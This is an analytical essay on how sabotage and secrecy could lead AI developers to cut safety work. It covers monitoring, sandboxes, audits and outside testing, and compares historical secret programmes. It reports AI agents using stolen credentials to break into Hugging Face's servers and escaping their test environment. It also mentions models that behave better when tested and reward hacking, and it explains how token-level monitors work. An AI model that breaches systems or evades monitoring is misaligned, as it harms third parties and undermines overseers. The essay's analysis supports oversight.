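*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI while safety research advances at a steady pace they do not control. Disaster becomes possible when the most capable system gets ahead of safety research. When this danger is high enough, the firms can restrain themselves without an agreement. The follower races until it catches up, while the leader moves a limited distance ahead of safety research and then pauses. In this model, a developer that has been set back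 will therefore hurry, but it adds no risk until it takes the lead.

Suppose A is at 10, B is at 8 and safety research is at 9, where one unit is a year of work at full speed. Safety research advances half a unit a year. If A pauses, it will be ahead of safety research for two years, with some risk of disaster throughout. If an attack instead knocks A back to 7, B has the most capable system, at 8. Even at full speed, B needs two years to catch up with safety research, and there is no risk of disaster until then.

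This is the best formal case for using sabotage to gain time, but it holds only if the attack destroys capability that A already has. If A keeps its weights, it is still at 10, and the attack only slows its next advance. The model also leaves out the main worry about sabotage, which is that a developer might cut its own safety work. Developers in the model can only move too fast. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Sabotage that drove AI projects into secrecy could therefore weaken the restraint that makes the extra time useful.

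### What the models leave out

In most of these models, a developer can gain ground quickly only by accepting more risk. Real developers can often find more chips instead, which after a short delay would save them more time. The models therefore probably overstate how much safety a well-funded developer would give up. They are more accurate for a developer that has already used its other options, as a Chinese developer short of chips might have.

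They also include little about what second place is worth. Armstrong and colleagues partly account for it through enmity, since a developer with low enmity loses little when its rival wins. *Against racing to AGI* argues that losing would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive advantage, because other countries could catch up later. If that belief cut enmity from 0.8 to 0.5, a leader 0.6 ahead would choose full safety. But if the loser can still catch up, it will probably finish its own system and use it. The developer that lost 1.4 in the first table would then be a real danger, unless it used its remaining time to restore the safety work it had cut.

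Uncertainty about the gap can make a successful attack worse than no attack. Suppose an attack sets B back by 0.2. A believes its lead has grown from 0.6 to 0.8 and chooses full safety. B then secretly recovers, which returns A's real lead to 0.6. B can now win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which it prefers to letting A win. The chance of disaster is then about 60 percent, compared with 25 percent if nobody had attacked. Officials disagreed widely about the damage to Iran in 2025, so such a mistake is easy to imagine.

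Anger could also cancel the benefit of setting a follower back. The models treat enmity as fixed, but an attack would probably increase it. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the race becomes safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does. If an attack sets B back by 0.1, A's lead grows from 0.6 to 0.7, or 17 percent. If it also raises enmity from 0.8 to 1, or 25 percent, the winner's safety falls from 0.75 to 0.7. A small attack on a follower may therefore make the race less safe, though a larger one could still make it safer.

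Finally, none of these models includes repeated attacks, which give a developer a separate reason to hurry. Suppose a system has a 75 percent chance of working safely if its developer releases it now, and a 95 percent chance after six months of tests. During those months, another attack could stop the project and let a rival win safely, an outcome the developer values at 0.2, compared with 1 for its own safe success. If the chance of such an attack is 5 percent a month, testing and immediate release are almost equally attractive. At 6 percent, the developer does better by releasing the system untested. The threat of another attack is most likely to make a developer skip tests when its system is nearly finished. A developer at an earlier stage might give up instead, as Iran seems to have done with its exposed enrichment plants.

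## Which AI safety work a hurried developer could cut

A developer who cuts safety work has to choose particular jobs to skip, and these differ in how much time skipping them would save and in whether anyone outside the company would notice. Race models omit these differences because they represent safety as a single quantity that a developer can reduce.

### What the work consists of

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety work at three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to stop a misbehaving model from reaching other systems. Once its own staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour. When it releases the model to the public, it adds protections against misuse.

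Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every new frontier model goes through automated tests. If the results are unclear, the company's safety advisers can recommend a "deep dive", in which experts spend longer drawing out the model's abilities, sometimes with experiments in a biology laboratory. The automated tests are quick to repeat on each new model, but deep dives take time and skilled people.

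Outside evaluation is largely optional under the same framework. OpenAI brings in other organisations if it decides that a model needs deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o for several months before its release. They also tested unfinished versions, so some of this testing ran alongside development and need not have delayed the release.

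Developers also have to check whether alignment training worked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulations of how a model will behave after release, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. This is difficult partly because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Monitoring is the only item on the list with a published estimate of how much compute it uses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks every token, the small unit of text a model produces. Simple detectors pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that need more compute. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that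 monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. Inference means running a model, which includes letting it practise tasks during the later stages of training.

That is a larger burden than in the earlier example of a developer that loses half its compute for nine months, where safety work took 5 percent of development compute and dropping it saved 18 days. Suppose instead that half of development compute goes to monitored inference and its monitors. The developer uses 20 units of compute on monitoring for every 100 on inference, so monitoring takes a sixth of that half, or a twelfth of all development compute. Development needs 600 unit-months (50 units for 12 months), so switching off the monitors frees 50 unit-months and brings the release forward by a month. If all development compute went to monitored inference and its monitors, switching them off would bring the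 release forward by two months.

Finally, a company can stage a release by giving a model to a small group of trusted users before everyone else. This delays sales, but it doesn't slow development.

### What saves time and goes unnoticed

The table sorts these jobs roughly by the time a developer would save by skipping them. The savings are estimates based on the figures above and on OpenAI's experience in 2025 and 2026.

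| Safety work | Known cost | Time saved by skipping it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing before release | Over 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, over several months | Weeks to months, if the release waits for it | Probably, because outside testers would know |
| Monitoring of training and internal use | About 20 percent of the inference compute it covers | One to two months in the earlier example | No, unless an insider talks |
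| Sandboxes and security checks | A two-week pause in some training in 2026 and a longer hold on one large run | Weeks or more | Only if a model gets out |
| Alignment audits | Unclear | Perhaps days to weeks | Only if the developer normally publishes them |
| Automated capability tests | Days | Days | Yes, if the developer normally publishes results |
| Alignment training | Unclear | Little, because the model would be less useful | Partly, from how the model behaves |
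| Staged release | Delayed sales | No development time | Yes |

Outsiders can notice a missing test only if they expect to see the results. OpenAI has promised to publish its safety findings with each frontier release, so a release without them would attract attention. But a government that wanted a very capable system for its own use might never release it. It could start using the system the day training ended, without publishing a report.

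Monitoring and sandboxes are probably the most worrying safety measures to cut. They use compute and engineering time throughout development, few people would know if they were missing, and they are the main protection against a model that misbehaves before release.

### Testing times since 2023

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but some now had less than a week for new models. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that testing had become less thorough, and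 that sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

OpenAI had another reason for shorter tests. It was releasing models more often, and the Preparedness Framework it published four days after the report says it needed automated tests to keep up. An automated test may find in a day what once took people weeks. But the testers complained about quality as well as time, so automation probably does not explain the whole reduction.

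If the report is right, competition helped cut one company's testing of some models from months to days, without any sabotage. That supports the view that developers trade safety for speed, but it also means that an attack could hardly have shortened this testing further. A developer that already tests for only a week can recover only that week by skipping final tests, not the three months in the earlier example.

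By August 2026 OpenAI was adding safety work. Its models had reached beyond their test environment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

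OpenAI went further in September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

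OpenAI still had strong competitors in 2026, but an accident and a more dangerous model seem to have led it to accept delays that it had been trying to avoid a year earlier. Competition alone therefore cannot determine how much safety work it does. However, OpenAI was choosing how long to pause, and it had not recently lost half its chips.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards better than the rival's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model in its highest risk category if a rival had already released a similar one.

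Other leading developers have written similar exceptions. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, partly because its rivals were pressing ahead.

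An attack would not itself trigger OpenAI's clause, but it could do so indirectly by letting a rival release a dangerous model first. The condition that OpenAI stay safer than its rival is a real limit when both companies publish their safeguards. It is hard to apply to a secret project in a hostile country, because OpenAI could not confirm what protections the rival used. In that case, a strict reading of the clause would not permit OpenAI to relax anything, though a company under pressure from its government might read it less strictly.

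Governments may also ask for speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes an argument it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a state drops safety rules to win the AI race and promises to restore them afterwards. Abiri finds versions of it in both the United States and China. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West) criticizes companies for using talk of an arms race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI. An actual Chinese or American attack would make such arguments much more persuasive.

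### The White House Accord and Chinese rules

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should assess them too. An independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

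In December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

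The auditor is the most useful part of the accord for this problem, because someone outside the company might find out if it quietly switched off its monitoring of internal use. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it only morally binding. If the government wanted a sabotaged company to hurry, it could tell the company to ignore the accord and wouldn't need to change any law.

The same weakness affects government testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A presidential order in June led to a wider framework for reviewing frontier models, but it is voluntary too. In September ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and its allies were still asking Trump to publish the framework. California and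 the European Union do have binding laws on frontier AI, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit them.

China has stronger legal controls over public chatbots. Since August 2023, companies that offer them have generally had to complete a government security assessment and register their algorithms. These checks mostly cover political and other prohibited content, and the rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese developer rebuilding after an attack could therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without going through the checks.

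In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, voluntarily promised to set up safety teams and test their models for serious risks. But Chinese developers publish less about such testing than the leading American companies do, so it is hard to tell how much an attack could lead them to cut.

### Reasons to keep the work

A hurried developer also needs a model that works, so cutting alignment training would save little time. It teaches models to follow instructions and to be honest about their limitations. It also discourages reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task. Without this training, staff would have to spend more time checking the model's work, for example to see whether it had fixed a program or only pretended to.

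That argument does not cover every danger. A model may do excellent work on ordinary tasks and still misbehave in rare situations, or when it has more power than it had in training. Developers need audits and monitoring to look for such behaviour, but they can often use the model well without them.

Abiri claims more broadly that good safety rules need not slow development at all. He cites a pilot of the US government's risk management guidelines in which 67 percent of participants said the guidelines streamlined their work. This shows that paperwork can help ordinary companies organise themselves, but it is weak evidence about stopping a large training run. OpenAI's account of its delays in 2026 is evidence against his claim.

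A developer that suspects tampering has a stronger reason to test its model, particularly if it fears that the attacker planted a hidden behaviour. The audits it will then need might also reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody planted. The bombing of a data centre gives a developer no added reason to test, so covert interference with training may reduce the safety margin less than physical destruction does, at least when the victim discovers the interference.

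OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 also suggests that safety work does not always come last in a shortage. After the Hugging Face incident, many research jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment jobs. A developer that had lost its data centre to an enemy would also have to choose which work gets the remaining capacity, but it would have a much stronger reason to put capabilities first.

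### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The space race is a comparable case, in which both sides had a setback within three months of each other. On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three American astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Although NASA was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon and had a presidential deadline of the end of the decade, it flew no crew until Apollo 7 in October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. Engineers removed flammable materials, replaced the pure oxygen in the cabin at launch with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen, and fitted a hatch that astronauts could open in seconds. NASA flew uncrewed missions in the meantime, and landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969.

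The Soviet Union knew about the Apollo 1 fire, and uncrewed tests of its own Soyuz spacecraft had gone badly, but it still launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 in April 1967. His parachute failed and he died on landing. The Soviet Union had flown no crews for two years, while NASA had flown ten, so it was somewhat like a developer that has fallen behind. Like NASA after the fire, it stopped crewed flights after Komarov's death, and its pause lasted 18 months.

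Both countries became more careful after their own accidents, even in the middle of a race, but the Soviet Union took a similar gamble despite the American accident. NASA was also still willing to take risks. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon, partly because it feared that a Soviet crew would get there first. This was only the third flight of the Saturn V rocket, and engines had failed on the second.

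OpenAI's pause in 2026 looks like a small version of the pause after Apollo 1. Both followed an accident that revealed a fault in the organisation's own work, and continuing without fixing it would have risked another accident. An enemy's bomb would reveal no such fault, so investigators would look for spies and weak defences, and engineers would have no new reason to doubt that their model was safe. Iran, too, responded to sabotage mainly by protecting its sites better.

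The developer's response therefore depends more on what it believes caused the damage than on what actually did. A developer that mistakes covert sabotage for its own error may check its work more carefully. If it blames an enemy for a real accident, it may check less carefully and leave the fault in place.

Some security measures would also help contain a dangerous model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut riskier jobs off from the internet, reduced permanent access rights and tested its defences against simulated attacks. These changes hinder both foreign hackers and models trying to get out. A sabotaged developer might therefore strengthen its sandboxes while shortening its expert tests and alignment audits. It would be less likely to lose control of the model during training but would know less about how the model might behave once the government used it.

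## How secrecy and security-service control affect safety review

A developer can cut a model off from the internet without stopping its staff from checking it. But a government whose project has just been sabotaged will also want to know who let the saboteurs in, and measures against spies can interfere with safety review far more than measures against hackers. Even if managers keep every scheduled test, fewer people may see the results, and those who do may be afraid to object.

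### From a spy hunt to a closed project

After sabotage, the shift to security-service control would probably begin with a hunt for insiders. Israel could kill Iran's nuclear scientists in June 2025 only because it knew where they lived, and Iran went looking for Israel's informants. Iranian police said they had arrested 21,000 suspects of various kinds during the 12 days of fighting. In August, Iran executed Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear researcher whom a court had convicted of giving Israel information about a colleague who died in the attack.

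In an AI project, the safety staff would be obvious suspects to an investigator looking for someone with wide access and contacts outside the company. People who audit a model need to see its training data, its code and the records of what it does, which is more than most employees see. Many also talk to outside testers as part of their job.

The government would then vet everyone who remained. Vetting can take months, and it is hardest on foreigners. Many leading researchers at American AI companies come from abroad, often from China. After a Chinese attack, some of them would presumably lose their access regardless of their record.

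Managers might also split the project into compartments, so that each employee learns only what his or her own task requires. This limits what one spy can steal, but also who can spot a mistake. As a made-up example, suppose 20 people see a design, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing a particular fault. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 88 percent. If compartments leave only five people who can see the design, the chance falls to 41 percent. If those five, fearing the consequences, would each report only half the faults they noticed, the chance that anyone reports this one is 23 percent. In practice, people on the same team tend to miss the same things, so losing outside reviewers probably does more damage than in this example.

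A government might go further and hand the project to its armed forces or an intelligence agency, which would make objecting riskier. An engineer who wants to postpone a launch is at worst a nuisance in a company, but after an attack could seem to be helping the enemy by causing delay. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, lost his American security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. He had objected to the policy rather than to a safety fault, but scientists with other kinds of doubts could see that voicing them might put their own clearances at risk.

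The project would cut its contacts with outside evaluators and stop publishing accounts of its accidents, which might show an enemy where it was weak. Without those accounts, other developers could repeat the same mistakes.

A government could stop at any point along this path. Iraq went far along it after 1981, but the best records of how secrecy affects safety come from the Soviet Union. The Soviet programmes were secret from the start, not in response to sabotage, so they are evidence about only the last part of the path.

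### Plutonium at Mayak

In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his longtime secret police chief, in charge of building a Soviet atomic bomb. The plutonium came from Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals whose workers lived in a closed city nearby. Its first reactor started in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Mayak adopted general radiation standards in 1948, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009). It also measured its workers' exposure from the beginning, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*. Until 1953 the average worker received about 200 milligrays (mGy) a year or more, compared with no more than 5 mGy in recent decades. Some workers accumulated 10,000 mGy over a longer period, a dose that would be fatal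 if received all at once. Workers who handled plutonium had no personal breathing protection until 1958. Managers could see from their own measurements how much radiation workers were getting, and they kept the plant running.

People outside the plant had no such measurements. The table lists the three main releases, with figures mostly from Standring and colleagues. A petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion radioactive decays per second. The millisievert (mSv) measures the likely harm to the body, and most people receive 2 or 3 a year from natural sources.

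| Release | Amount | People in the affected area | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste dumped in the Techa river, 1949 to 1956 | Over 100 PBq | 28,000 in riverside villages | Averages of 35 to 1,700 mSv among the 7,500 people evacuated |
| Explosion of a waste tank, 1957 | 740 PBq, about 90 percent of which fell close to the site | 270,000 in 217 settlements | Average of 570 mSv to the bone marrow in the three nearest villages |
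| Dust from the dried bed of Lake Karachay, 1967 | Estimates from 0.02 to 0.2 PBq | 41,500 | Average of 13 mSv for the 4,800 people living closest |

About 98 percent of the radioactivity in the Techa River entered it between December 1949 and November 1951. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* records that villagers drank the water and cooked with it. The authorities began restricting use of the upper river in 1951, but did not do so further down until 1956. They moved most of the 7,500 people away in 1953 or later, after the villagers had received most of their dose. If the villagers had known in 1949 what was in the river, they could at least have looked for other water.

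Haste was a cause as well as secrecy. Beria wanted plutonium quickly, and safer storage would have taken time to build. Secrecy meant that nobody with an interest in clean water could object. This also happened in a democracy. The American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, released large amounts of radioactive iodine over its neighbours in the 1940s and 1950s, and the government disclosed most of this only in 1986.

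The plant remained dangerous after Beria's execution. Nearly four years later, in September 1957, the tank exploded after its cooling system failed. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* reports that the authorities cleared the most contaminated settlements within 10 days, but took up to 250 days to clear others 35 to 55 kilometres away. Estimated external doses were 650 to 1,300 mGy in the first group and 50 to 270 mGy in the second.

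Soviet doctors began collecting health data on the affected population in the early 1950s. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that the releases became public only as the Cold War was ending. Russian and American scientists then studied about 30,000 of the plant's workers and more than 60,000 residents, and their findings now inform international radiation limits. For about thirty years, engineers storing similar waste in other countries had no proper account of how a tank like theirs had exploded.

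### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so it had a weapons programme to hide as well as an accident. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian side of the programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

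According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026), laboratory staff had complained about airborne spores, clogged filters and skipped maintenance checks before the accident. Senior officers heard about the release but did not inform the city authorities or the Defence Ministry in Moscow, so secrecy also kept the news from the government that owned the laboratory.

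Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. The evidence against this explanation comes mainly from *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families. They identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. They knew both the home and workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, and 60 of those had lived or worked in a strip about 4 kilometres long that ran south from the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew steadily in that direction on only one day that fitted the dates of the illnesses.

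Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. Health workers then visited patients' homes, gave antibiotics to their households, and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. Posters warned people about meat and sick animals. In mid-April clinics began offering a vaccine to 59,000 people, about 80 percent of whom received at least one dose. The military took little or no part in the response.

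Inhaled spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness, and antibiotics during that time can prevent it. According to the dates Meselson and colleagues collected, at least 27 of the 66 people who died first felt ill on 12 April or later, at least ten days after breathing in the spores. If the officers had told the city which way the wind was blowing, doctors could have given antibiotics to everyone in the strip. No one can say how many of the 27 would have lived, but because the laboratory did not warn the city, doctors lost most of the time in which they could have helped them.

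The illegal purpose of the work was a strong motive for the cover-up, and that motive might not apply to a secret AI project. But a government that had just been attacked would have a different reason to hide an accident, since admitting one would show its enemy that the project was in trouble.

### What Iran keeps from inspectors

A state can keep some of its work more secret than the rest. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, a civilian agency, ran the enrichment plants that IAEA inspectors visited. Weapons research belonged to the military. Since 2011 the main body for it has been the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Persian initials). Mohsen Fakhrizadeh founded SPND and led it until his assassination in 2020. Inspectors asked for years to interview him, but Iran never let them.

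This division predates the sabotage. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, well before Stuxnet, and Iran had tried to hide that work too. Iran let inspectors into its enrichment plants for years but kept them away from the people who understood weapon design, which suggests that a state will protect those people first. IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material rather than review safety, but people who visit a plant every few weeks would probably notice a serious accident, and SPND's laboratories had no such visitors.

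An AI developer under government pressure could make a similar division by moving its most capable model to a defence laboratory while still sending its public models to outside testers. The published test results would look as reassuring as before, but they would not cover the most capable model.

### Rickover's reactors

The strongest evidence against a simple link between secrecy and accidents is the US Navy's reactor programme, which Admiral Hyman Rickover ran from 1949 to 1982. Its designs were secret, and many still are. The Navy was also in a hurry, because it wanted nuclear submarines before the Soviet Union had them. Yet the Navy says no accident in one of its reactors has ever released enough radiation to harm people or the environment.

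Rickover did not skip tests to save time. He had a full-size copy of the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, built on land in Idaho. In 1953, before the submarine was launched, his engineers ran it at full power for about four days, long enough to have crossed the Atlantic. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported straight to him, so local managers could not suppress bad news, and captains wrote to him about problems at sea. He also held a post in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose safety advisers reviewed his designs. In 2003 the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* cited his programme as an example for NASA, partly because its managers sought out dissenting opinions.

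The Soviet navy kept its reactors secret too, with much worse results. In July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant at sea, and the boat had no backup cooling system. Sailors improvised one inside the reactor compartment, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.

Rickover kept information from outsiders, but inside the programme he made sure that it reached someone who could stop the work. This, rather than how much each navy told the public, was the difference. At Mayak the managers had the information but were under orders to produce plutonium, and at Sverdlovsk the warnings apparently never reached anyone who acted on them. Rickover also had good reasons to be careful, because his crews slept a short walk from the reactor and one serious accident in a harbour might have led ports to refuse nuclear ships.

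Even his programme was not completely safe. The submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive in 1963 with 129 men aboard. Navy investigators thought that a pipe had probably burst and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to surface. The reactor may have followed its safety rules and still contributed to the loss of the ship.

Rickover's methods would be harder to apply to AI. His engineers could measure radiation, and they understood the physics well enough to know which readings were dangerous. No comparable instrument can measure whether a model might act against its developers' intentions. Reviewers have to argue about ambiguous evidence, so it matters more that many different people can see it.

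### A government-run AI project

Some American proposals would impose similar secrecy on AI development. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would take over the leading AI work and move a few hundred researchers to a secure site. He thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make the technology safe. An attack on an American data centre would make both ideas much more popular.

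A single project might be in less of a hurry, since it would have no product launches and no domestic competitors. The race formula used earlier, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, gives an idea of the possible gain. Suppose one American company is 0.1 ahead of another and 0.4 ahead of its closest Chinese rival, and enmity between all of them is 0.8. The leader's safety level is then only 0.125. If the two American companies merge, the nearest rival is 0.4 behind and the level rises to 0.5. But American companies may not fear each other's success as much as they fear China's. If enmity between them is only 0.2, the leader's safety level is already 0.5 before the merger, so merging does not raise it.

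The formula also leaves out how review would change inside the merged project. Competing companies sometimes find faults in each other's models and hire each other's critics, and a single secret project would lose both checks. A project without commercial rivals can still rush, as Beria's did because Stalin feared the American bomb.

China has begun to restrict travel by its AI researchers and executives even without an attack. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading ones to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. Such a rule also makes it harder for Chinese and foreign safety researchers to meet and compare methods. Sabotage would give the Chinese government a much stronger reason to extend it.

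Secrecy about internal models is a problem at private companies too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because the model may already have caused trouble inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. That incident arose much earlier in development than pre-release testing. If a classified project's model did the same, the project might not tell the victim where the attack had come from.

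### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to protect secrets without discouraging safety staff, even in a company that no foreign state is known to have sabotaged. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

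OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

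The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and he says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company objected to her access to an executive's email. Her joint letter of 8 October with Korbak and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says she had been using this access for recruiting, with permission, and had asked the IT department to remove it. It adds that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its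 short-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. OpenAI has not released its findings, and the researchers' account is detailed but comes from one side. Both could be partly right, since someone can break a rule about information while doing safety work in good faith. That is especially likely when the rules are new, and Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. A company recovering from sabotage would also be writing new rules as it went, with more suspicion and less time.

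Whoever is right, other employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with outside experts are still safe, so the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues say this has already begun, although they have an obvious interest in saying so. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details private, including fairness to the people involved. Employees of an ordinary company can at least publish their side, but publishing the same letter from inside a classified project might have been a crime.

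The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to stop working with METR or to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not stop working with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

The second fear is harder to judge. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. The pilot gives them less, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors,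 the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. No public evidence connects these limits with the dismissals, and a company might well start any new programme cautiously.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers will know what the team could not check. Nobody outside Mayak or Compound 19 could have known what went unchecked there.

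GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that outside evaluators working inside a company can examine more while following stricter security controls. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. A government taking over a project after an attack would probably stop the public reports first. It could still keep the evaluators if they already had security clearances and a right to report to someone outside the project, as Rickover's representatives could bypass the shipyard manager. These arrangements would be much harder to make after an attack, during a spy hunt.

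## When the attacker is harmed by a rival's rushed project

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project has reason to care whether the rival's safety reviewers keep their jobs if an accident in the rebuilt project could reach its own territory, though it might not care otherwise.

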